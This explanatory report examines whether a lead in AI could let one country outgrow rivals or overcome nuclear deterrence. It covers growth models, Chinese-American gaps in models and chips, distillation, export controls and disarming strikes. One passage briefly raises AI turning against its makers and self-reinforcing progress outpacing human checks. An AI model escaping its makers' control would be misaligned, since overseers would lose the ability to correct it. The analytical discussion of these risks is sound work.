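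How much copying helps a follower depends on the AI it already has. Suppose the leader's research runs at 100 times human speed and the follower's engineers need six months to take apart and reproduce a new product. The leader would make 50 years of ordinary progress in those six months, and the copy would be obsolete. If the follower's AI is only slightly worse than the leader's, it can speed up its copying too.

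*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how governments could verify limits on AI, includes a simple model of how a lead changes over time. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. Suppose that fraction is 5%. If the two countries' own research were equally productive, the gap would halve about every 14 months. If the leader's research instead added one point a month more than the follower's, the gap would settle at 20 points, where the follower's monthly gain from copying (5% of 20) offsets the leader's extra point. A leader could therefore stay ahead for a long time without pulling further away. To keep pulling away, the leader would need a research advantage that grows with its lead and stays larger than the follower's gain from copying.

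### Who would be left behind next

Davidson's last objection is that the coalition could itself split. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of world output and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49. Then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives four reasons why they might join anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as a belief in democracy, that made a later split unlikely. AI might help them make binding promises to stay together. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. He finds shared ideology and the single-country case the most convincing.

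The fourth reason does not help a coalition of democracies, the bloc Davidson thinks most likely to try. By his figures, the United States would produce about half of that coalition's output, so it would be well placed to outgrow its allies next. The allies would have to rely on shared values or American promises, and Patell and Guest's work suggests that such promises would be hard to make believable.

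### Energy from space

Growth on Earth would slow once the leader reached technological maturity, and followers could then catch up. Davidson argues that a leader could prevent this by claiming resources nobody owns yet, above all the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

If each country claimed resources in space in proportion to its economy, no country's share would change. But a country whose technology temporarily let it produce 90% of world output could claim 90% of the solar system's energy, and would keep that share permanently, even after its rivals had copied all its technology.

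It is less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim nearly everything, and Davidson leaves the question open. Other countries might try to stop it if they realised what was at stake, or the leading country might persuade them that it would respect their independence.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that the first country to build solar collectors in orbit around the Sun would have a large advantage. It could mine asteroids for material, then use the energy from the collectors to mine and build more. Most of the construction would come at the end. In one plan the essay discusses, 99% of the material is mined in the last four of 31 years. The essay estimates that a rival starting four years after a $500 million project would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. A country could also put its collectors closer to the Sun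 and leave a rival's in shadow.

These estimates describe an industry that does not exist. The essay's author expects construction to take 20 to 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion. A country would need to stay ahead for much of that time, and rivals might notice what it was doing. In a comment on the essay, Davidson guesses that growth on Earth could give one country a decisive advantage before anyone built much in space.

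A leader would have a stronger position if it could keep others from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers whether a state could do this by filling nearby orbits with debris. Forethought's shorter article, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, points out that rockets carry little shielding today and could carry much more without adding too much weight. There may be better ways to block launches, since armed forces probably already think about shooting down missiles as they take off.

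Davidson tentatively concludes that the country that leads in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He does not know whether any country would make that effort or whether it would succeed. He adds that the leader might not be the United States. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to automate industry.

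### A model with copying in it

Sytsma's report starts from the same disagreement but treats copying as one of several forces that act at once. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore balance. A small lead might therefore qualify if it keeps growing, while a large lead that is shrinking does not.

Sytsma tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap (x) measures how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap (z) measures how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI, and the hardware gap (h) measures how much more computing equipment and infrastructure the leader has. All three are logarithms, so a gap of zero means the two are equal and a gap of 4.6 means the leader has 100 times as much.

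The leader begins with a head start. Once that has faded, the gaps change as follows, with Sytsma's symbols slightly simplified:

Yearly change in x = ax + βz

Yearly change in z = ρx + dz, less a penalty if z is larger than h

Yearly change in h = gh + μy

Here y is the income gap. The numbers a, d and g measure how each gap affects itself. If a is negative, copying shrinks the technology gap over time. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, and the gap grows. The number β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely, ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and μ measures how much extra income the leader turns into extra hardware.

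When hardware is plentiful, the penalty disappears and the first two equations decide the outcome. The gaps close only if both of these conditions hold:

a + d < 0

a × d > β × ρ

The first condition means the gaps shrink on average when left alone. The second means copying and the spread of AI are strong enough to overcome the loop in which use improves technology and better technology encourages more use.

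Sytsma gives several illustrative cases. In the "scaling wall", AI progress slows and the follower copies quickly. In the "development flywheel", the follower also copies quickly, but the leader learns a great deal from using its AI. In the "intelligence explosion", better AI speeds up AI research. Both a and d are negative in the first two cases, so those cases meet the first condition but differ on the second.

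| Case | a | d | β | ρ | a × d | β × ρ | Result with plentiful hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.005 | The gaps close |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 | The gaps grow |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | The gaps grow |

The gaps eventually halve about every four years with the scaling wall's numbers, but double about every year with the flywheel's. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the ratio of the leader's technology level to the follower's. In the flywheel case, a leader whose technology started 10% better would be 21% ahead after one year, 46% ahead after two, and about 21 times as advanced after five.

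A hardware shortage would greatly slow this down. The leader could learn only from the AI it had the hardware to run, so it would have to spend its extra income on chips, data centres and power stations before its technology improved. With Sytsma's other numbers for the flywheel, the gaps would take about four and a half years to double instead of one. They would still grow, because the leader would keep outspending the follower on hardware. Sytsma calls this a "hardware moat".

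A country can therefore lose ground even if its AI models are almost as good as its rival's. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma applies this to DeepSeek's R1 model, which narrowed the gap in technology but did not give China more data centres or wider use of AI in its economy. But China is good at building infrastructure on a large scale, so it might gain an advantage this way without the best models.

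### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In half the runs, investors quickly moved money to wherever it was most productive, and in the other half they moved it slowly.

The gaps tended to close in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. In the remaining runs the gap was growing but smaller, and on average the leader was only about 30% richer after 20 years.

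A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one. The share in which gaps tended to close hardly changed. A head start therefore affects how soon a growing gap becomes enormous, but does not determine whether it grows.

About 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap had self-reinforcing AI progress (*a* > 0). Only 82 runs reached that gap without it, and 80 of those relied on the hardware moat. In Sytsma's shorter article, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing progress and about 10 years with it, though some runs with it took only three years.

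Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In the most forceful version of a policy he calls "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research, restricts its hardware supply and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into new equipment. This prevented a 100-fold gap in 92.8% of the runs without self-reinforcing progress but in only 11.5% of the runs with it. The strongest version of a milder policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented such a gap in only 19% of the runs without self-reinforcing progress and in fewer than 1% of those with it.

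Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing progress, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began early enough. It fits the other runs less well because force made a large difference in them. At a five-fold gap, weak denial prevented the extreme outcome in 30% of those runs and strong denial in 93%.

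It is also unclear how a follower would carry out such a policy. The closest existing example is controls on chip exports, which the leader uses. A follower five times poorer than the leader would have to find other ways to restrict the leader's supplies.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

These shares, 39% to 62%, depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his numbers, above all the range for a, which determines whether AI progress feeds on itself. They are not the probability that one country will become 100 times as rich as another, and Sytsma does not present them that way.

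He drew values of *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start. In the ranges he used, *d* is always negative, so a positive *a* makes *a* × *d* negative. The second condition then fails, and the gaps grow whenever hardware is plentiful. The model shows what would follow from self-reinforcing progress, but it provides no evidence that such progress will happen.

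Readers can adjust the result to their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcing progress is. The gap reached 100-fold in 1,942 of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive a (about 78%), and in 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%). For someone who accepts everything else in the model, a 10% chance of self-reinforcing progress implies about a 13% chance of a 100-fold gap, and a 90% chance implies about 70%.

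The upper limit of 0.5 depends on several guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months and assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast. He also assumes that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of it stays with the leader after others copy the rest. If a tenth stayed with the leader instead, the limit would be about 0.2.

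Another problem is that this calculation estimates a fixed advantage in how fast the leader's technology improves each year. In the model, a multiplies the existing gap, so that advantage keeps rising as the leader pulls ahead. The estimate and the model agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the lead grows faster in runs near the top of the range than the estimate justifies.

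The results for denial depend on similar choices. Even the strongest form of denial lowers a by only 0.06, so an initial value of 0.3 would fall to 0.24, and AI progress would still reinforce itself. Sytsma's finding that denial rarely works against an intelligence explosion therefore follows partly from his assumption that denial can do little to slow one. The 92.8% success rate in the other runs comes from only about 80 cases.

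Sytsma notes that he could have let copying become stronger as the gap widened. This would make sense, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Gaps that grow forever in the present model would then stop growing once they became very large. A permanent 50-fold lead might still be enough for a government that wanted lasting dominance.

### What both models leave out

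Neither model includes war. Davidson deliberately ignores the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one country from pulling ahead, and Sytsma measures income, not military power. A much poorer country, especially one with nuclear weapons, may still be able to resist a rich one.

Alliances are mostly missing from these models too. Davidson considers trading blocs but not military ones. Sytsma's model has only two economies, so no third country can sell chips to the follower, share research with it or change sides. The two economies also don't trade goods or services, although trade with the leader could make the follower richer and help it learn.

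Both models treat each side as a single actor. In Sytsma's model, each economy uses AI efficiently and saves a fixed share of its income, with no regulators or unhappy workers to slow it down. A leading economy whose citizens opposed new data centres or resisted losing their jobs might spend much less of its extra income on hardware than the model assumes.

Both also leave out loss of control over AI. Sytsma assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want and can replace people in every kind of work. He shows that the gaps could still grow if AI were an imperfect substitute for people, but he doesn't model AI turning against its makers. Self-reinforcing progress, which drives nearly all the extreme outcomes in his model, would also leave people the least time to check each new system before it helped build the next.

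The model's omission of war matters most for the advice that a follower should act early. In the model, acting early means restricting trade and technology while the gap is small. A real follower might have few such restrictions to impose, which would leave it with sabotage or preventive war.

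## How quickly rivals have caught up so far

Whether a lead in AI grows or shrinks depends partly on how fast followers can copy it, and the economic models relied largely on guesses about that speed. Researchers have since measured it for AI models and for chips. The best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones, but Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only about 4% as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia in 2026.

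### The gap between models

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. This is also a rough comparison of China with the United States, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored open-weight models on a common index of tests and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

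A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a Chinese company had matched Fable 5.1 within 52 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, which suggests that being an American company with plenty of chips is not enough to stay near the frontier.

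The lag seems to have shrunk during 2025 and changed little since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a similar method but a different index, estimates it at almost ten months for DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024 and two to three and a half months by mid-2026. The research group Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, according to its list of findings, *Open-weight models*. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in time stays the same.

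In cybersecurity the gap is longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months for two other Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged one of those models significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

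Raschka's figure of three months is lower than Epoch AI's six to seven partly because Epoch AI made its estimate before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The tests also measure different things. A general index averages many skills, so a model can come close to the leader overall and still be far behind in one skill.

Developers may also prepare their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A government judging its military lead should therefore give more weight to private tests and to cybersecurity than to a general index.

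All these comparisons cover only released models. Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases a matching model three months after the release. The public lag is three months. If the Chinese company released its model as soon as it was ready, the real lag is seven months. If it also used its model internally for four months first, the real lag is three months.

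In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and Chinese laboratories have reportedly started to keep their best models to themselves. The real American lead could therefore be longer or shorter than the public record suggests, though American companies have more computing power and so are better able to build models they do not sell.

### How much distillation explains

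Distillation is the most disputed explanation for the short gap. A follower can ask the leader's model hard questions and train its own model to give similar answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the case, which comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

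In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies had drawn billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It says they got around restrictions on Chinese users through a grey market of intermediaries, and saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

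The agencies did not estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Some of their dates are also doubtful. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. The same official said Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

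Moonshot says that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, improved because of original design changes. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that Moonshot improved the model again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese progress is all copying, but it is not conclusive, because Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. The American agencies also accuse it of taking significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

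If distillation explains most of the catching up, American companies could slow China by withholding their best models or, as the agencies recommend, by subtly altering the models' answers to suspected distillers. These measures would gain little time if Chinese engineering explains most of it. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

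American developers borrow too, and now build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. A government that cut all ties would therefore also lose something, though probably less than its rival.

### Published research, theft and independent discovery

A follower can learn a lot without access to the leader's models. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and developers everywhere adopted it. Leading American companies now publish much less about their best systems, but Chinese companies that release their models' weights usually explain how they built the models, so the American companies' rivals learn from each other.

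Rivals can steal what companies do not publish. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit Chinese firms. A rival that stole a finished model's weights would immediately close the gap with that model, but would still need chips to run it.

Secrecy does not stop rivals from making the same discovery independently. In December 2026, after AI companies had used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The warning appeared in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, which favours careful disclosure and opposes slowing research. The history of the field supports the warning. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence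 agency, had secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974, but American academics found them independently and published them in 1976 and 1977.

That example suggests a lead of a few years at most, in a period when people did all the research. If two countries have AI systems of similar ability working on the same problem, the second discovery could follow much sooner. It could also take longer if the first depended on computing power that only the leader had.

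### The gap in chips

Within AI, China has caught up least in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and worked out how much power the computers inside could use. They then estimated which Huawei chips would have been available to fill the buildings.

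Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. The estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. The paper projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

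Comparing two sites shows how much computing power each country can concentrate in one place, which matters for training very large models, but production figures are a better guide to each country's total. Somala and Bye (2026) project in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip that year also has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Together, these differences mean Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much new computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

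American export controls are a large part of the reason. They restrict China's purchases of the machines that print the densest circuits, and Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce its own before 2030. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory would roughly triple over the same period, so easing Huawei's memory shortage would expose a shortage of computing power.

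Another reason Chinese companies want foreign chips is that the software for Chinese ones is unreliable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects this to keep developers on Western chips where they can get them. Even so, demand for Huawei's chips in China is so high that the company has postponed selling them abroad, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

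Beijing is also partly responsible for the shortage. It has told Chinese technology companies to limit their use of Nvidia hardware to operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware, and wants domestic suppliers to meet most of the demand at home. This leaves Chinese developers with less computing power now but gives Huawei customers, income and experience. Over a decade or more, export controls could therefore speed up the growth of the industry they were meant to hold back. Anthropic finds little evidence of this so far and points out that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began.

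### What export controls have slowed

Chinese companies' models are surprisingly good if the companies have so few chips. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every six months, as Sytsma assumed, a follower with an eighth of the leader's computing power for training would have to wait three halvings, or 18 months, to match the leader's current models. The measured gap is much shorter.

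Chinese companies have made up some of the difference with American chips. Anthropic cites an American prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of servers allegedly diverted to China, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia. American law restricted the sale of chips but not remote access to them. China's remote access to foreign computing power was equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure roughly equals Huawei's entire output for the year.

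Distillation and good engineering explain more of the difference. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, so their advantage in training is smaller than their advantage in total chips.

The controls have therefore slowed Chinese chipmaking much more than they have slowed Chinese models. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Supporters can argue that Chinese companies with unlimited chips would have caught up by now, and Anthropic notes that Chinese executives say computing power is one of their main constraints. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, but its competitors' statements that they are short of chips are still useful evidence. Opponents can point out that the gap in models shrank while the controls were in force.

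In November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. This is a better test of whether these channels explain the short gap. If they do, the gap should widen as Chinese companies use up the chips and data they already have. Washington would spoil the test if it changed course and sold China advanced chips. CFR, an American think tank, calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

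### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that followers do not catch up easily, because weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was a century ago, despite global trade and cyber espionage. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Engineers learn to make these work together through years of trial and error, and blueprints don't record what they learn. A state that steals the designs still lacks the experience, laboratories and specialised suppliers.

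Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in 1906. Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909, because its civilian industries already had most of the necessary skills. China took longer to field a rival to the American F-22 stealth fighter, although it had far more information about the F-22, some of it from spying, than Germany had about Dreadnought. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service about 11 years after the F-22, and the early aircraft relied on Russian engines.

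The J-20 has since become better evidence that rivals can catch up. China now equips it with Chinese engines and has built more of them than the United States built F-22s. The 11-year delay was valuable to the United States, but temporary. Instead of matching the leader's expensive weapons, a follower can also buy weapons that threaten them, such as missiles aimed at airfields and aircraft carriers.

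AI may also spread more easily than aircraft. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that military AI would spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial AI, and more slowly if armed forces needed systems with no civilian equivalent. An AI model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original even if its new owner doesn't know how the developers made it.

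The machines that make advanced chips fit Gilli and Gilli's argument much better. They contain over 100,000 parts from specialised suppliers in several countries, and China has spent years trying to match them. The two kinds of evidence are consistent, because software has spread in months while the hardware needed to use it at scale has taken years. Whether military AI spreads as quickly as software or as slowly as fighter aircraft will depend on how much new equipment, secret data and training it needs.

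### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology (one with uses in almost every industry) throughout their economies, and that inventing it first matters less. He therefore thinks the number of months between models is the wrong thing to measure.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and other new scientific industries, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, though many Americans expected it to. According to Ding, this was because American companies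 adopted computers more widely and American universities trained more people to use them.

Ding considers China better at invention than at adoption, so judging it by its best models would overstate how fast it is rising. Beijing is trying to improve adoption. Reuters found that it encourages distillation partly because small, cheap models are easier to use in factories. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster in its economy and security services.

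Two features of AI could weaken Ding's argument. Earlier technologies spread slowly because companies had to train workers and rebuild factories, but an AI system that can do a whole job might require less training and rebuilding. Armed forces may also be able to adopt AI without waiting for the rest of the economy to do so. Anthropic expects that a government will be able to put some new military abilities into use within weeks, though the history of military purchasing gives reason to doubt this.

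### A short gap in models and a long gap in power

Two countries with equally good models could still differ greatly in power. If one has five times as many chips, it can run five times as many copies of its model, so it can test more designs, search more networks for weaknesses and automate more work. The United States had about that advantage over China in May 2025. A leader that stays only a few months ahead may also profit from each new model before the follower matches it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

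A country that is behind in AI can have other strengths that make up for it. Even with slightly worse AI, China could use its large manufacturing industry to build more drones or robots than the United States could. The United States would then be behind in some of the things that decide wars, despite having better models.

Even a follower that is well behind can cause serious harm. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. They used GLM-5.3, the model that was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, to turn the fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A few months earlier, Firefox's developers had used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The leader's better model helped to find and fix the weaknesses, but a follower with a weaker model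 could use each published fix to learn where to attack.

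## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

China and Russia both have nuclear weapons, and either could destroy American cities however far behind it fell in AI. An AI lead could therefore give the United States control over them only if AI removed that threat.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, conclude that whether nuclear deterrence survives AGI matters more than who builds AGI first. The winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives. If it fails, the one country with usable nuclear weapons could demand tribute or annex territory, and its rivals would take great risks to prevent that.

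### What a disarming attack would have to do

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country can have this ability with fewer warheads than its enemy, as long as enough of them survive. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places.

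Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to defeat such forces in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles launched in reply. A real attack would probably combine all three.

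Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes, and underwater drones could then follow any submarine it found. The defender could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one might lose everything it hoped to gain.

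AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. Satellites already collect more images than human analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so foreign developers have pictures to train their software on. But the defender has cheap countermeasures. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks and move the real ones at night or under cloud. In a war it could also shoot down satellites.

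Even very good tracking might not be enough. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance against each one.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to disrupt an enemy's command system, and the hardest to assess. Hacking might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy more weapons. But the American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. Britain's submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

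Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger Govind Pimpale says the United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each of 11 incoming warheads would use all 44 and give about a 63% chance of stopping every warhead, assuming that the shots were independent and the enemy used no decoys.

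### Fearon's argument that deterrence will hold

James Fearon makes a detailed case that nuclear deterrence would survive AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To reverse this, AI would have to provide either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence.

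Fearon thinks debates about AI become useless if one side can assume that AI could do anything. If AI could brainwash a country's leaders, for example, that country might have several bigger problems than nuclear weapons. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do.

AI could not break the laws of physics or predict a truly private random choice. If a general chooses a route by tossing coins in a closed room, the enemy has no information from which to predict the route until the order goes out. A submarine captain could choose a course the same way. AI also could not exactly predict events that depend on vast numbers of hidden interactions, which Fearon compares to predicting next week's lottery numbers.

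A disarming strike would face all these limits at once. Thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles, software and people would have to work the first time, while the enemy tried to interfere. Air traffic controllers can learn from experience how to run a very complex system, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. AI could run simulations, but Fearon does not see how it could reliably estimate the chance of success.

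An attacker could test some parts of a first strike in advance. For example, a navy that thought it was tracking every enemy submarine could check its predictions whenever one returned to port. But it could not test a simultaneous attack on all of them, or learn how the enemy would respond. Better AI would not solve this problem by itself, because the attacker lacks information about forces that the enemy is hiding.

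A cyberattack on the command system would probably disrupt it only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons. Fearon expects governments to separate their nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and to protect radio orders with encryption and printed tables of random codes. Ordinary encryption is less reassuring since AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, but no amount of computing can break a code that is secret, random, as long as the message and never reused.

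Even a perfect shield against ballistic missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders, and a government could use similar routes for small nuclear weapons. It could also hide weapons in the sea or in orbit. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where enemy ships could not reach them.

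Pimpale is less worried about Poseidon, because it can strike only near a coast, where sonar and ordinary torpedoes might stop it. Smuggled bombs would be harder to find, but a government that hid them abroad would risk losing control of them or starting a war if the other side discovered one.

North Korea is Fearon's main example of what a weak nuclear state can do. Its population is about 7% of America's and 2% of China's. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, according to Winter-Levy, yet they cannot safely invade it and have failed to make it give up its weapons. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a country like this would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. He concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a leading state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

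North Korea also had China as an ally and conventional weapons that could hit Seoul, and it survived for more than fifty years after the Korean War before its first nuclear test. Its small nuclear arsenal is also the kind that AI could most easily help an attacker destroy. The example is therefore good evidence that wealth alone does not overcome deterrence, but weaker evidence about what a large technological lead could do.

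### Geist and the limits of computation

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks some of the obstacles come from computer science itself. In a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2025) explains two reasons why more data might not reveal where an enemy's weapons are.

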